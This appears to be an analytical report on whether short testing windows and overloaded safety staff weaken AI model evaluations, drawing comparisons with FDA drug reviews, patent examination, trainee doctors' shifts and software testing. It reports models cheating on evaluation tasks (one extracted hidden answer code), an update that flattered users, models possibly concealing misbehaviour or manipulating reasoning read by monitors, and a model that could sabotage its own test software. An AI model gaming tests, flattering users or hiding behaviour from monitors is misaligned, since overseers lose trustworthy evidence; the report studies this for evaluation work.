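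In June 2026, METR wanted to set an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, which requires tasks the model fails. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to give a quick answer. Mythos 5 completed some that no public model METR had tested before could do. It still misread some detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which results to focus on. But METR could not set an upper bound from these tasks, and said it would have to develop more hard ones.

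METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend in earlier models and on a little extra information from Anthropic. It said a more confident assessment "would require more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer", so more days of access alone would not have been enough.

AISI reached the same limit with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. With only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its set of narrow cyber tests, which would take a person up to 12 hours. AISI could not tell how quickly their performance would decline on longer tasks, because the set had none.

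Testing earlier doesn't necessarily remove uncertainty. METR (2026) recorded its observations on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. That gave managers far longer to consider the results than they had with the earlier models whose dates are public. METR was still uncertain, though it thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. For a broader view, it referred readers to its November assessment.

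### One model, three time horizons

METR's main measure of AI ability is the time horizon. Its result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a scoring decision can matter more than the length of a test. METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most of the tasks, it hires skilled people to do them and records how long they take. It then has the AI model attempt every task six times.

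A model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The model may finish such tasks much faster than a person.

METR could in theory complete the roughly 1,000 runs in about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. The software breaks and some tasks need repair, and then several people review the attempts in which the model may have cheated. This supports the critics of short windows, since an evaluator with three days could complete the runs but would not have time to check them.

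Checking was especially important with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts.

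| How METR treats attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | — |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Excluding the runs that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval around the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR's tasks were also too short to support the result, since METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

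Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work as instructed. But a model that finds a way around the task's rules may be very capable, and scoring it as a failure could hide that. Repeating the runs would narrow the confidence intervals but would not help METR choose a scoring rule.

With more time, METR could also repair the faulty tasks, reword its instructions and test again. It thinks the wording affects how often models cheat. Cheating is unlikely to disappear, though, since AISI found that every model in an analysis of its cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat. In the end, METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

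METR had another concern that a longer window would not address. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, and METR took some comfort that OpenAI had detected it. If later models appear to misbehave less, they may be better behaved or may have learned to hide it. METR said outsiders could not tell which through traditional pre-deployment testing, because telling the two apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems. For this question, *r* in the formula is close to zero for outside testers.

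By November 2026, METR had a new set of tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some would take people far longer than the original ones, and others were more open-ended. These harder tasks came months after METR had needed them for Mythos 5 and Sol. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure, even with the new set.

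### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In the cases described so far, testers lacked time or suitable tests. But in April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, even though some of its testers had already noticed that something was wrong.

OpenAI began the release on 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday 27 April, it could see from early use that the model was flattering people and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

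OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery to several training changes that had each looked useful separately. One rewarded the model for replies that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited the flattery.

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before release. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried it in a comparison with the existing version seemed to like it. Experts also tried it by hand. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and nobody had told the experts to look for it, but some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

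OpenAI then had to decide whether to trust the good scores or a few testers' impressions. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI does not give lack of time as a cause. That isn't conclusive, because the company was explaining its own mistake and may have found a missing test easier to admit than a hurried launch. A delay might also have helped if the uneasy experts had used it to work out what was bothering them. They could perhaps have written a simple sycophancy test in a few days. But nothing in the account suggests that they asked for more time, or that managers would have given their doubts more weight a week later.

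The formal results looked good because that test was missing, and repeating the other tests for another month would not have made them look worse. But the decision to set aside the experts' doubts seems the more direct cause, because it was the company's last chance to act on evidence of the problem and stop the release. People had noticed the flaw, at least vaguely, within the time they had.

A longer user trial might even have made matters worse. OpenAI measured the trial's success partly by users' ratings, and it acknowledges that users sometimes prefer more agreeable replies. Those ratings had also helped train the model to flatter. Another two weeks of the same trial would probably have given managers more positive ratings to set against the experts' doubts.

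Most of the changes OpenAI announced concerned what it tests and how it decides whether to launch. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when test scores are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and give direct feedback, which would add time before some launches. Volunteers could then describe what bothered them instead of only choosing the reply they liked better.

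## How heavy the workload of safety staff is, and whether automation relieves it

A longer testing window adds staff hours only if testers are free to use it. Four testers who spend half their time on a model for four weeks do no more work on it than four who spend all their time on it for two weeks. Developers hope that AI will do enough of the work to make up for the shortage of staff time. So far, AI seems to help a lot with running tests and much less with deciding what to test.

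### Team sizes and working hours

External evaluators work in small groups. METR, for example, has a team of six at Anthropic, and Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI. Eleven people contributed to METR's November study of public models, by Kinniment and colleagues. Two of them, Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes, had also written the October review of Anthropic's risk report with one colleague.

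Between September and November 2026, METR published its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, two reviews of parts of Anthropic's risk report, an assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, and the November study. It also examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 and agreed to work inside OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Some of the same people evidently do several of these jobs, though METR has other staff and a list of publications doesn't show how many hours anyone worked.

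Money and applicants don't seem to have been METR's main problem. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits a successful round of hiring to generous donors and strong interest from candidates. METR took on researchers, made some of its infrastructure contractors full-time, and hired a chief operating officer. But new staff take time to train, and METR keeps taking on new kinds of work. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR was exploring ways to test whether models would take catastrophic actions in practice, as well as whether they could.

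Counting a company's releases underestimates the work its safety staff do. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had three teams test for dangerous abilities: Bio, Cyber and the newly formed Takeoff Intel. A fourth team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised their report. The teams tested several ordinary checkpoints, several helpful-only checkpoints and the release candidate, and they repeated the agentic tests on every one.

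The published figures on working hours are about AI workers in general. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports that some OpenAI and Anthropic employees described to the BBC weeks of more than 90 hours during major pushes. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, who left in 2025, worked at least 70 hours most weeks and went in at weekends "just to catch up or make sure things aren't broken". The article doesn't connect any of these hours to safety testing. Safety staff face the same launch dates and may work similar hours, but that is a guess. Nobody quoted in the Washington Post's account of the GPT-4o launch said how many hours the testers had worked.

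The evidence of strain is more direct at the UK's AI Security Institute. Staff there have taken leave because of mental-health difficulties, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Lee (2026) in South Korea's Electronic Times. The article attributes the anxiety and burnout among AI researchers largely to studying how AI could harm society, and a longer testing window would do little about that. Whatever the cause, the institute has fewer people to run its tests while staff are on leave.

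Staff departures don't reveal much about workload. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 out of concern that AI could cause human extinction. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports his warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. When Jan Leike and William Saunders left OpenAI in 2024, they complained about the company's priorities and about rushed safety work. Their complaints are more relevant to workload, but safety work can be rushed even when a team has enough staff.

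### How a heavy workload weakens a test

A heavy workload can make results worse even if nobody is tired. In an invented example, four testers each set aside 40 hours to read transcripts. At five minutes per transcript, they can read 1,920. If the model misbehaves in one transcript in 1,000, they have about an 85% chance of seeing it at least once. Then a second model arrives in the same week, and they split the same 160 hours equally between the two. They now read 960 transcripts from each model, and the chance of seeing the misbehavior in each falls to 62%. If both models misbehave at this rate, the testers have a 38% chance of seeing it in both.

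Busy testers also have less time for elicitation. On one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental harness as with the standard one. A team with time only for the standard harness would have reported less than half the score the model could reach, with no sign in the results that it was too low.

A stretched team also cannot easily spare a second person to check each test. Someone who built a test knows what it is supposed to show, and may mistake a strange result for a glitch. Anthropic's stress-testing team is a sensible protection against this, but it reviews a report that the testing teams wrote, so it could miss a grading error that those teams had not noticed.

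Outside testers add to the load on company staff. For METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores, answered a questionnaire about the model's abilities, and made a member of its AI R&D Intel team available for an interview. This greatly reduced the testing METR had to do but shifted some of the work to Anthropic. Longer testing windows would add to the load because employees have to oversee outside evaluations for as long as they last, as Charnock and colleagues point out. They also note that the employees who know how to set up secure access may not have time to do it. They suggest common standards, to shorten negotiations over terms, and a dedicated liaison for evaluators. A liaison would free up time for the company's own testers, provided the role isn't given to one of them.

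Incidents also take up staff time. In the eight weeks before it released Astra, OpenAI had to investigate the Hugging Face attack and tighten its internal security because of the model's cyber abilities. Just after the launch, evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Some of this work probably fell to people who would otherwise have been testing Astra, though OpenAI also moved staff and computing power to safety work after the attack.

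Neither the misconfiguration that Anthropic blamed for its three incidents nor OpenAI's slow response to early signals establishes that staff had too much to do. The emails in which OpenAI executives cited the release schedule are stronger evidence of overwork, but managers chose to put the schedule first, and more testers would not necessarily have changed that choice.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own test software

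A team with too much to do can hand some of its work to the model it is testing. In the system card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff, "under time pressure", had used the model extensively through the coding tool Claude Code to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems.

Anthropic acknowledged that having a model repair the software used to test it could be circular. A model that wanted to hide harmful goals could make a small change to the software so that some successful attacks counted as failures. The model would then look less capable than it was, and the company might release it with weaker safeguards. Staff would have trouble noticing, because they would be relying on the altered software to catch such a model.

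Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" and had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, since Anthropic may have gathered some of the evidence for it with tools that the model had helped to repair. The first depends instead on how well Anthropic understands the effects of its own training. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that Anthropic acknowledged the problem without resolving it.

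METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) summarises a further argument from Anthropic's separate report on sabotage risk, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from an assessment like the company's. If that is right, the circularity largely disappears, because a model that can't deceive its testers can't secretly corrupt their tools. But the argument depends on good tests of the model's ability to deceive, and at least one of them, which measured how well the model could choose when to take a harmful one-time action, was doubtful. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 2* (2026), notes that the elicitation was too weak for Anthropic to have much confidence in the result, and that the company had no alternative test.

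METR also had its own evidence, including its measurement of Opus 4.6's time horizon and early results from several unreleased tests. The model presumably did not work on METR's software. The safety case therefore did not depend entirely on tools the model had helped repair, and deliberate sabotage was probably unlikely.

Accidental errors seem a more realistic worry. A model can introduce an error while fixing a grading program, and a hurried tester can accept the change without reading it closely. Anthropic warned that as deadlines stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Its two reasons for confidence don't address this risk, since a model can make mistakes without having hidden goals.

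Testers could reduce both risks by having an older, better-understood model make the repairs, requiring a person to approve every change to the grading code, or running a few tasks with known answers through the repaired software. The last two take staff time, which the team was short of. Anthropic said it was monitoring the problem and developing ways to reduce it.

In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and that releases a month or two apart leave outside testers too little time to make up for it. The first claim may be fair for the automated tests, but Anthropic also used outside experts to attack the model, ran trials with human participants and consulted external experts on the final results.

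### How much of the work AI can take over

AI is most useful where there is too much material for people to read. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for security incidents. At five minutes each, reading them would have taken people about 40 million hours, which is too many to cover by hiring more staff.

Automated sorting of transcripts from an ordinary test is harder to evaluate. Suppose that 20 out of 3,200 transcripts contain a serious problem, and that an AI sorter flags 80% of those and 4% of the harmless ones. Staff then read about 143 transcripts in 12 hours, instead of all 3,200 in 267 hours, and find 16 of the 20 problems. To check for missed problems, they might read 100 random transcripts that the sorter did not flag. That would take more than eight hours, and they would have only about a one-in-eight chance of finding any of the four missed problems. The sorter saves them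 a lot of time, but they could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had missed nothing.

AI also speeds up the engineering. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

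METR's task resembles setting up test software because in both, the programmer can quickly see whether a change has worked. If the same speed-up applied to the two days of set-up in the earlier three-day example, the four testers would have about 60 hours for searching instead of 32. Their chance of finding the flaw that takes 100 hours on average to find would rise from 27% to 45%. This estimate is rough because METR's task was not a safety test. The pilot also compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

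The total saving depends on how much of the work AI can help with. If a campaign takes *H* tester-hours and AI makes a share *a* of them *k* times as fast, staff still need *H*(1 − *a* + *a*/*k*) hours. For a campaign of 320 hours, this gives:

| Share of the work AI can help with | Hours left if AI makes it 1.8 times as fast | Hours left if AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 284 | 240 |
| 50% | 249 | 160 |
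| 75% | 213 | 80 |

If releases come twice as often, the same team has 160 hours for each. AI would then have to do half the work without help from staff just to keep the tests as thorough as before.

Designing new tests is one part of the work that AI does not yet do well. In a study published in November 2026, METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The article does not give the number of designs. If they were independent, none useful out of five would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, while none out of 50 would lower that limit to about 6%. METR's researchers may also have strict standards, though they are the kind of people who would have to use the tests.

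Evaluators have needed help creating tests. METR had too few hard tasks for Mythos 5, and Apollo lacked suitable experiments for Opus 4.6. Faster computers and better sorting would not have supplied either. In one task from METR's November work, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reviewing a company's case that its model is safe probably requires some of the same judgement.

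OpenAI's figures on its own research show a similar pattern. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work, Kahn reports. That figure measures how much the agents worked, so it doesn't mean OpenAI got four times as much done. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once, and researchers handed very little high-level planning to the agents. A tester who leaves an agent running overnight may therefore find in the morning that it stopped after an hour to wait for help.

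Automation can also create work for safety staff. In mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and someone has to make sure agents behave safely in them. Companies do much of this checking with automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that this method was becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can manipulate their written reasoning or do some complex tasks without it.

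Staff have to judge more for themselves when a model does too well on the automated tests. Scores below certain thresholds would have let Anthropic easily rule out that Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, but the model roughly reached those thresholds. So the company relied mainly on staff impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the employees surveyed thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, though some thought it might with much better tools around it. Anthropic said it might build more tests of long tasks, but might also have to depend more on expert judgement in future.

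## What studies of hurried and tired workers show in other fields

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of how haste or tiredness affects AI testers, but researchers have studied both in people who do comparable work. Drug regulators and patent examiners have limited time to decide whether to approve an application. Software testers look for faults under time pressure, and trainee doctors must avoid mistakes during very long shifts.

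### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced no time limits when it reviewed new drugs. That year Congress let it charge drug makers fees, and in return the FDA had to review nine in ten applications on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. For standard drugs it was 12 months, later cut to 10. If the FDA missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in staff funding. Once a drug was late, the agency had much less reason to hurry, because that drug could no longer count towards the target.

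*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examines the timing of 1,034 FDA drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, it estimates the rate at which the FDA approved drugs that were still waiting. For priority drugs under the new time limit, the rate was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped almost twelvefold. Drugs submitted before the limits took effect show no such peak. When the limit for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, approvals began to surge in the tenth month, a shift that is hard to explain except by the deadline.

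This pattern, called bunching, lets researchers compare drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with other drugs. Both groups went through the same agency under the same rules, but the staff who approved the first group had a deadline approaching. If haste makes decisions worse, drugs in that group should cause problems more often.

Carpenter and colleagues tested this on 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They controlled for the disease each drug treats, its novelty, its priority status, the year, and the maker's experience. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. The intervals below are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

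| What happened after approval | Odds ratio, near-deadline drugs against others | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA added a boxed warning, its most serious kind | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| The drug left the market for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| The maker stopped selling at least one dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

An odds ratio of 3.27 would raise a 5% chance of a boxed warning to about 15%. The confidence intervals are very wide because few drugs get such warnings and even fewer are withdrawn, so the true effect on withdrawals could be modest or very large. The result for dosage forms is compatible with no effect.

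The researchers suspect that the damage happens in the last stage of a review, when FDA staff may consult outside experts and settle the label that tells doctors how to use the drug safely. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Drugs under the deadline system were also less likely than earlier drugs to go before an expert committee. Near-deadline drugs may have gone before a committee less often than the rest, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. In the earlier example of a two-week test campaign, a delay also cut into the last steps.

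An FDA deadline is more like an AI launch date than any other situation in this section, because missing it has immediate, visible consequences, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. But FDA reviewers mostly check evidence that a drug maker has gathered over many years, whereas AI testers have to gather much of theirs during the testing window. A deadline at the FDA therefore mainly puts the quality of the decision at risk, but at an AI company it can also make the test results less reliable. The pressure to approve is probably also stronger at an AI company, because it judges its own product, while FDA staff don't sell the drugs they review.

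### The dispute over the FDA's deadlines

Carpenter published an earlier version of this finding with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in March 2008. They reported that 14% of drugs approved near the deadline later had a serious safety problem (a boxed warning or a withdrawal), compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

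The FDA was partly right. Carpenter admitted that the team had left out four or five boxed warnings, but said that the FDA's records had missed "a whole bunch" of them. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. The correction reduced the odds ratio from about 5.3 to about 3.4. Near-deadline drugs still had the higher rate, but the rates represent only about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others, so a few more errors could change the result considerably.

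Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, which would leave only a small and perhaps unusual group to compare them with. In the corrected data, though, only 28% of the drugs were approved in the two months before a deadline. Throckmorton may have been counting something else, such as the FDA's first decision on each drug rather than its final approval.

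Two studies from 2017 reached opposite conclusions. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings*, looked for anything in an FDA review that might predict later safety problems. The regulatory affairs society RAPS reports that they studied more than 200 drugs, of which 11 were later withdrawn and 30 got boxed warnings, and that closeness to the deadline predicted neither. The team, which included Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had disputed the 2008 study, concluded that the problems were probably not detectable before approval with the data reviewers now have. If so, they are like the flaws for which *r* is zero in the earlier formula, and more review time would not have helped.

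The other study covered 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them for a median of 11.7 years. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that near-deadline approval was associated with a higher rate of safety problems. The study included biologics (medicines made from living material), while the FDA's team studied only small-molecule drugs. The researchers also counted 59 FDA safety communications, along with 61 boxed warnings and three withdrawals. Having more events gave them a better chance of detecting an effect, although some were less serious.

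On balance, the evidence favours a real association, but it is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because they cover overlapping periods and must share many of the same drugs. None of the studies assigned drugs to deadlines at random, and difficult applications may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by matching near-deadline drugs with similar ones, but they acknowledge that they could match only on characteristics they could measure.

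### The rush to approve in December

Regulators also hurry when they have no formal deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) examined more than 8,000 drug approvals in the US, Europe and Asia. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the US and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the US, and before the Lunar New Year in Asia.

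Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same kind of disease approved in the same year. The researchers think staff at the drug regulators were finishing pending work before a break. The December figures for the US and the EU were similar, though the US estimate was less certain. For drugs approved in the last ten days of a month, the increase was about 24% in the US but only about 8% in the EU.

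The December study also contains some evidence about workload. In years when regulators made an unusually large share of their approvals in December, the drugs approved that month had more reported adverse effects. In the US, an increase of nine percentage points in December's share was associated with about 10% more reported adverse effects per drug. Cohen and colleagues can't tell whether this happened because staff had too much to do or because they wanted to improve a disappointing annual total.

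Adverse-effect reports are a rough measure of safety, since more widely used drugs generate more of them. The December pattern in the US remained after the researchers adjusted for how widely people used each drug. They also checked whether companies were timing their applications to get a lenient December review. Drugs whose application dates made them due for a decision in December were no worse than others, which makes it less likely that December's drugs were riskier to begin with.

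Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons why hurried regulators would approve more drugs rather than reject more. Politicians and the public judge agencies by how many drugs they approve, and nobody sees the harm that a rejected drug would have done. Drug makers, and often patients, object to a rejection at once. Regulators also approve about 60% of applications, so they may come to treat approval as the normal result. The study doesn't include the dates of rejections, so the researchers could not check whether rejections also rise in December.

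The study also does not establish that faster review is bad overall. The researchers estimate that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the US and the EU, but this assumes that haste caused the extra reports and that the drugs caused the deaths in them. They could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, and if regulators are normally too cautious, a more lenient review might save lives. The benefits of earlier access could be large, since average FDA review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But these benefits are an argument for faster review all year round and give no reason to relax the standard just before a holiday.

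### Patent examiners with less time for each application

The US patent office offers something closer to an experiment on how time limits affect work. Its examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. The hours allotted depend on the technology and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10% to 15%. After five promotions, an examiner would have between 44% and 59% of the original hours for the same kind of application.

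Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The extra patents were of below-average quality, which suggests that the examiners had not simply become better at recognising good inventions. The patent office assigns applications largely without regard to merit, so senior examiners should not be getting better ones.

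The data cover 1.4 million patent applications, far more than any of the drug studies. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports that examiners at grade 14, who have less time, had a 29% higher grant rate than those at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling every examiner's time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. That estimate is less certain than the comparison between grades, because junior examiners already have the most time and nobody has observed them with twice as much.

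The main rival explanation is that examiners may grant more patents as they gain experience. Written Description's *Frakes & Wasserman on Time-Crunched Patent Examiners* (2014), a post by an academic who had commented on the paper at a conference, notes that Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had already found that more experienced examiners grant more patents. Following the same examiners over time helps to separate the effect of experience from the effect of having less time, since experience builds gradually while the time allowance drops on the day of a promotion. But a promotion may also bring more independence, and an examiner with less supervision might grant more patents whatever the time limit.

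Patent examiners who have too little time grant more applications because the burden of proof is on them. Frakes and Wasserman explain that an examiner has to presume an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it has to grant it. If applicants had to prove their case, the same shortage of time would probably lead to more rejections.

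AI companies have used both rules. When a company releases a model unless its tests find something alarming, an unfinished test favours release, just as an unfinished search favours the patent applicant. Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes treated a model as dangerous because they could not rule out that it was, and under that rule an unfinished test leads to stronger safeguards. How much a short testing window harms the decision depends partly on which rule the company is following.

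There is also a reasonable argument for leaving patent examiners short of time. Lemley pointed out in 2001 that companies license or go to court over very few patents, so it may be cheaper to have courts examine those few closely than to give examiners more time for every patent. Developers who rely on monitoring after release make a similar argument, but a court can usually still cancel a bad patent after a dispute begins, while some harm from an AI model can't be undone.

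### Shorter shifts for trainee doctors

Regulators and patent examiners are short of time for each case. Trainee doctors, known in the US as residents, instead work long shifts, which can last 24 hours or more. Trials have given conflicting results on whether shortening those shifts reduces mistakes.

In 2004, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues published a trial in which trainees in intensive care made fewer serious errors on a schedule without the longest shifts. A much larger trial, iCOMPARE, later assigned whole training programmes to standard or more flexible limits on working hours. The more flexible limits did not meaningfully increase patient deaths. Both findings can be true because colleagues catch many errors before they harm anyone, and most errors that reach a patient are not fatal.

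Landrigan's next large trial, ROSTERS, is harder to reconcile with his first. In *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020), Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues compared two schedules in children's intensive care units at several hospitals. Trainees worked some shifts of 24 hours or more on one schedule, and rotated through day and night shifts of at most 16 hours on the other. Each unit used both schedules in a randomised order, so the researchers could compare it with itself.

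Landrigan and colleagues expected shorter shifts to reduce serious errors. They found that trainees on the shorter shifts slept more and did better on tests of alertness, but made significantly more serious errors. Safety worsened at only some of the sites, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, an announcement from one of the institutions that ran the trial.

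The likely reason is that the hospitals shortened the shifts without hiring enough people to cover the missing hours, so each trainee had more patients. JournalFeed's *ICU Resident Shift Length and Effect on Patient Safety* reports that shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors after the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per trainee. Shorter shifts also meant more handoffs, in which one doctor passes patients to another and may forget to mention something.

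Suppose a hospital unit always has 20 patients and employs ten trainee doctors who each work 80 hours a week. There are 168 hours in a week, so on average 4.8 trainees are on duty, with 4.2 patients each. If the hospital cuts their hours to 60 and hires nobody, an average of 3.6 are on duty, with 5.6 patients each. The trainees are better rested, but each has a third more patients to look after at once.

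This makes long hours and high load separate problems, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. The adjusted result does not prove that load caused the errors, because the hospitals did not set the number of patients per trainee at random. That number may have varied with other differences between the units, such as how ill the children were or how many senior doctors were present. A trial that shortened shifts and kept the load constant would settle the question better. The medical editor Peck quotes the researchers as saying that future efforts must deal with hours, workload and handoffs together.

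An AI company could make the same mistake if it stopped its testers from working nights before a launch but kept the same launch date, staff and list of tests. The testers would be more alert, but they would have less time to review each transcript.

### Many hurried testers or a few unhurried ones

Software testing is the work most like AI testing. In a Finnish experiment on the effect of having less time, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012, *More Testers*) had 130 university students look for defects in a text editor. The researchers had planted 24 defects in the features under test, and the students also found real ones. One year's class of 79 had two hours each, while the next year's class of 51 had no time limit and took 9.9 hours on average.

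Hurried students found an average of 7.6 defects each, compared with 11.3 for unhurried students, but they found more than three times as many per hour. Five hurried students, working ten hours in total, found 19.3 different defects, 71% more than one unhurried student found in about the same time. The researchers concluded that several people under time pressure can do better than one person without it.

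That comparison holds the total hours constant and changes the number of people. A launch date usually leaves the team the same size but gives it less time. Researchers can use the same data to study that case too.

| Number of testers | Different defects found with two hours each | Found with about ten hours each | Gain from the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 11.3 | 49% |
| 5 | 19.3 | 25.4 | 32% |
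| 10 | 25.8 | 32.5 | 26% |
| 40 | 40.9 | 44.4 | 9% |

Five people given about five times as long found about a third more defects. The extra time helped large groups least, because someone else had often found the defect already. A fortieth tester still occasionally found something new, because many of the defects were noticed by only one or two people. A developer that can't move its launch date therefore has reason to bring in more testers who work independently. Choosing people with different skills would also help.

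The experiment doesn't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of stopping early. Testers find the easy defects first, so a relaxed tester would also have a high hourly rate after two hours. An earlier study that Mäntylä and Itkonen describe suggests that this distinction matters. Its inspectors read software documents without time pressure, and the researchers counted what each had found after a given time. Three people reading for two hours each together found 22.5% of the defects, and one person reading for six hours found 21%, so dividing up the work made almost no difference. Mäntylä and Itkonen think real pressure would have changed that result, but their own experiment can't confirm it, because the hurried students worked in a supervised classroom while the others worked on their own and reported their own hours.

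Hurried students did not raise more false alarms. About 82% of a hurried student's reports were valid, compared with 73% of an unhurried student's. For a group of five hurried students, the figure dropped to 69%, because their valid findings overlapped while their mistakes mostly did not. The ten hours also don't include the work of sorting the reports and merging duplicates. In AI testing, checking results can take longer than the runs, so a large group of hurried testers could move the delay to the people who read their reports.

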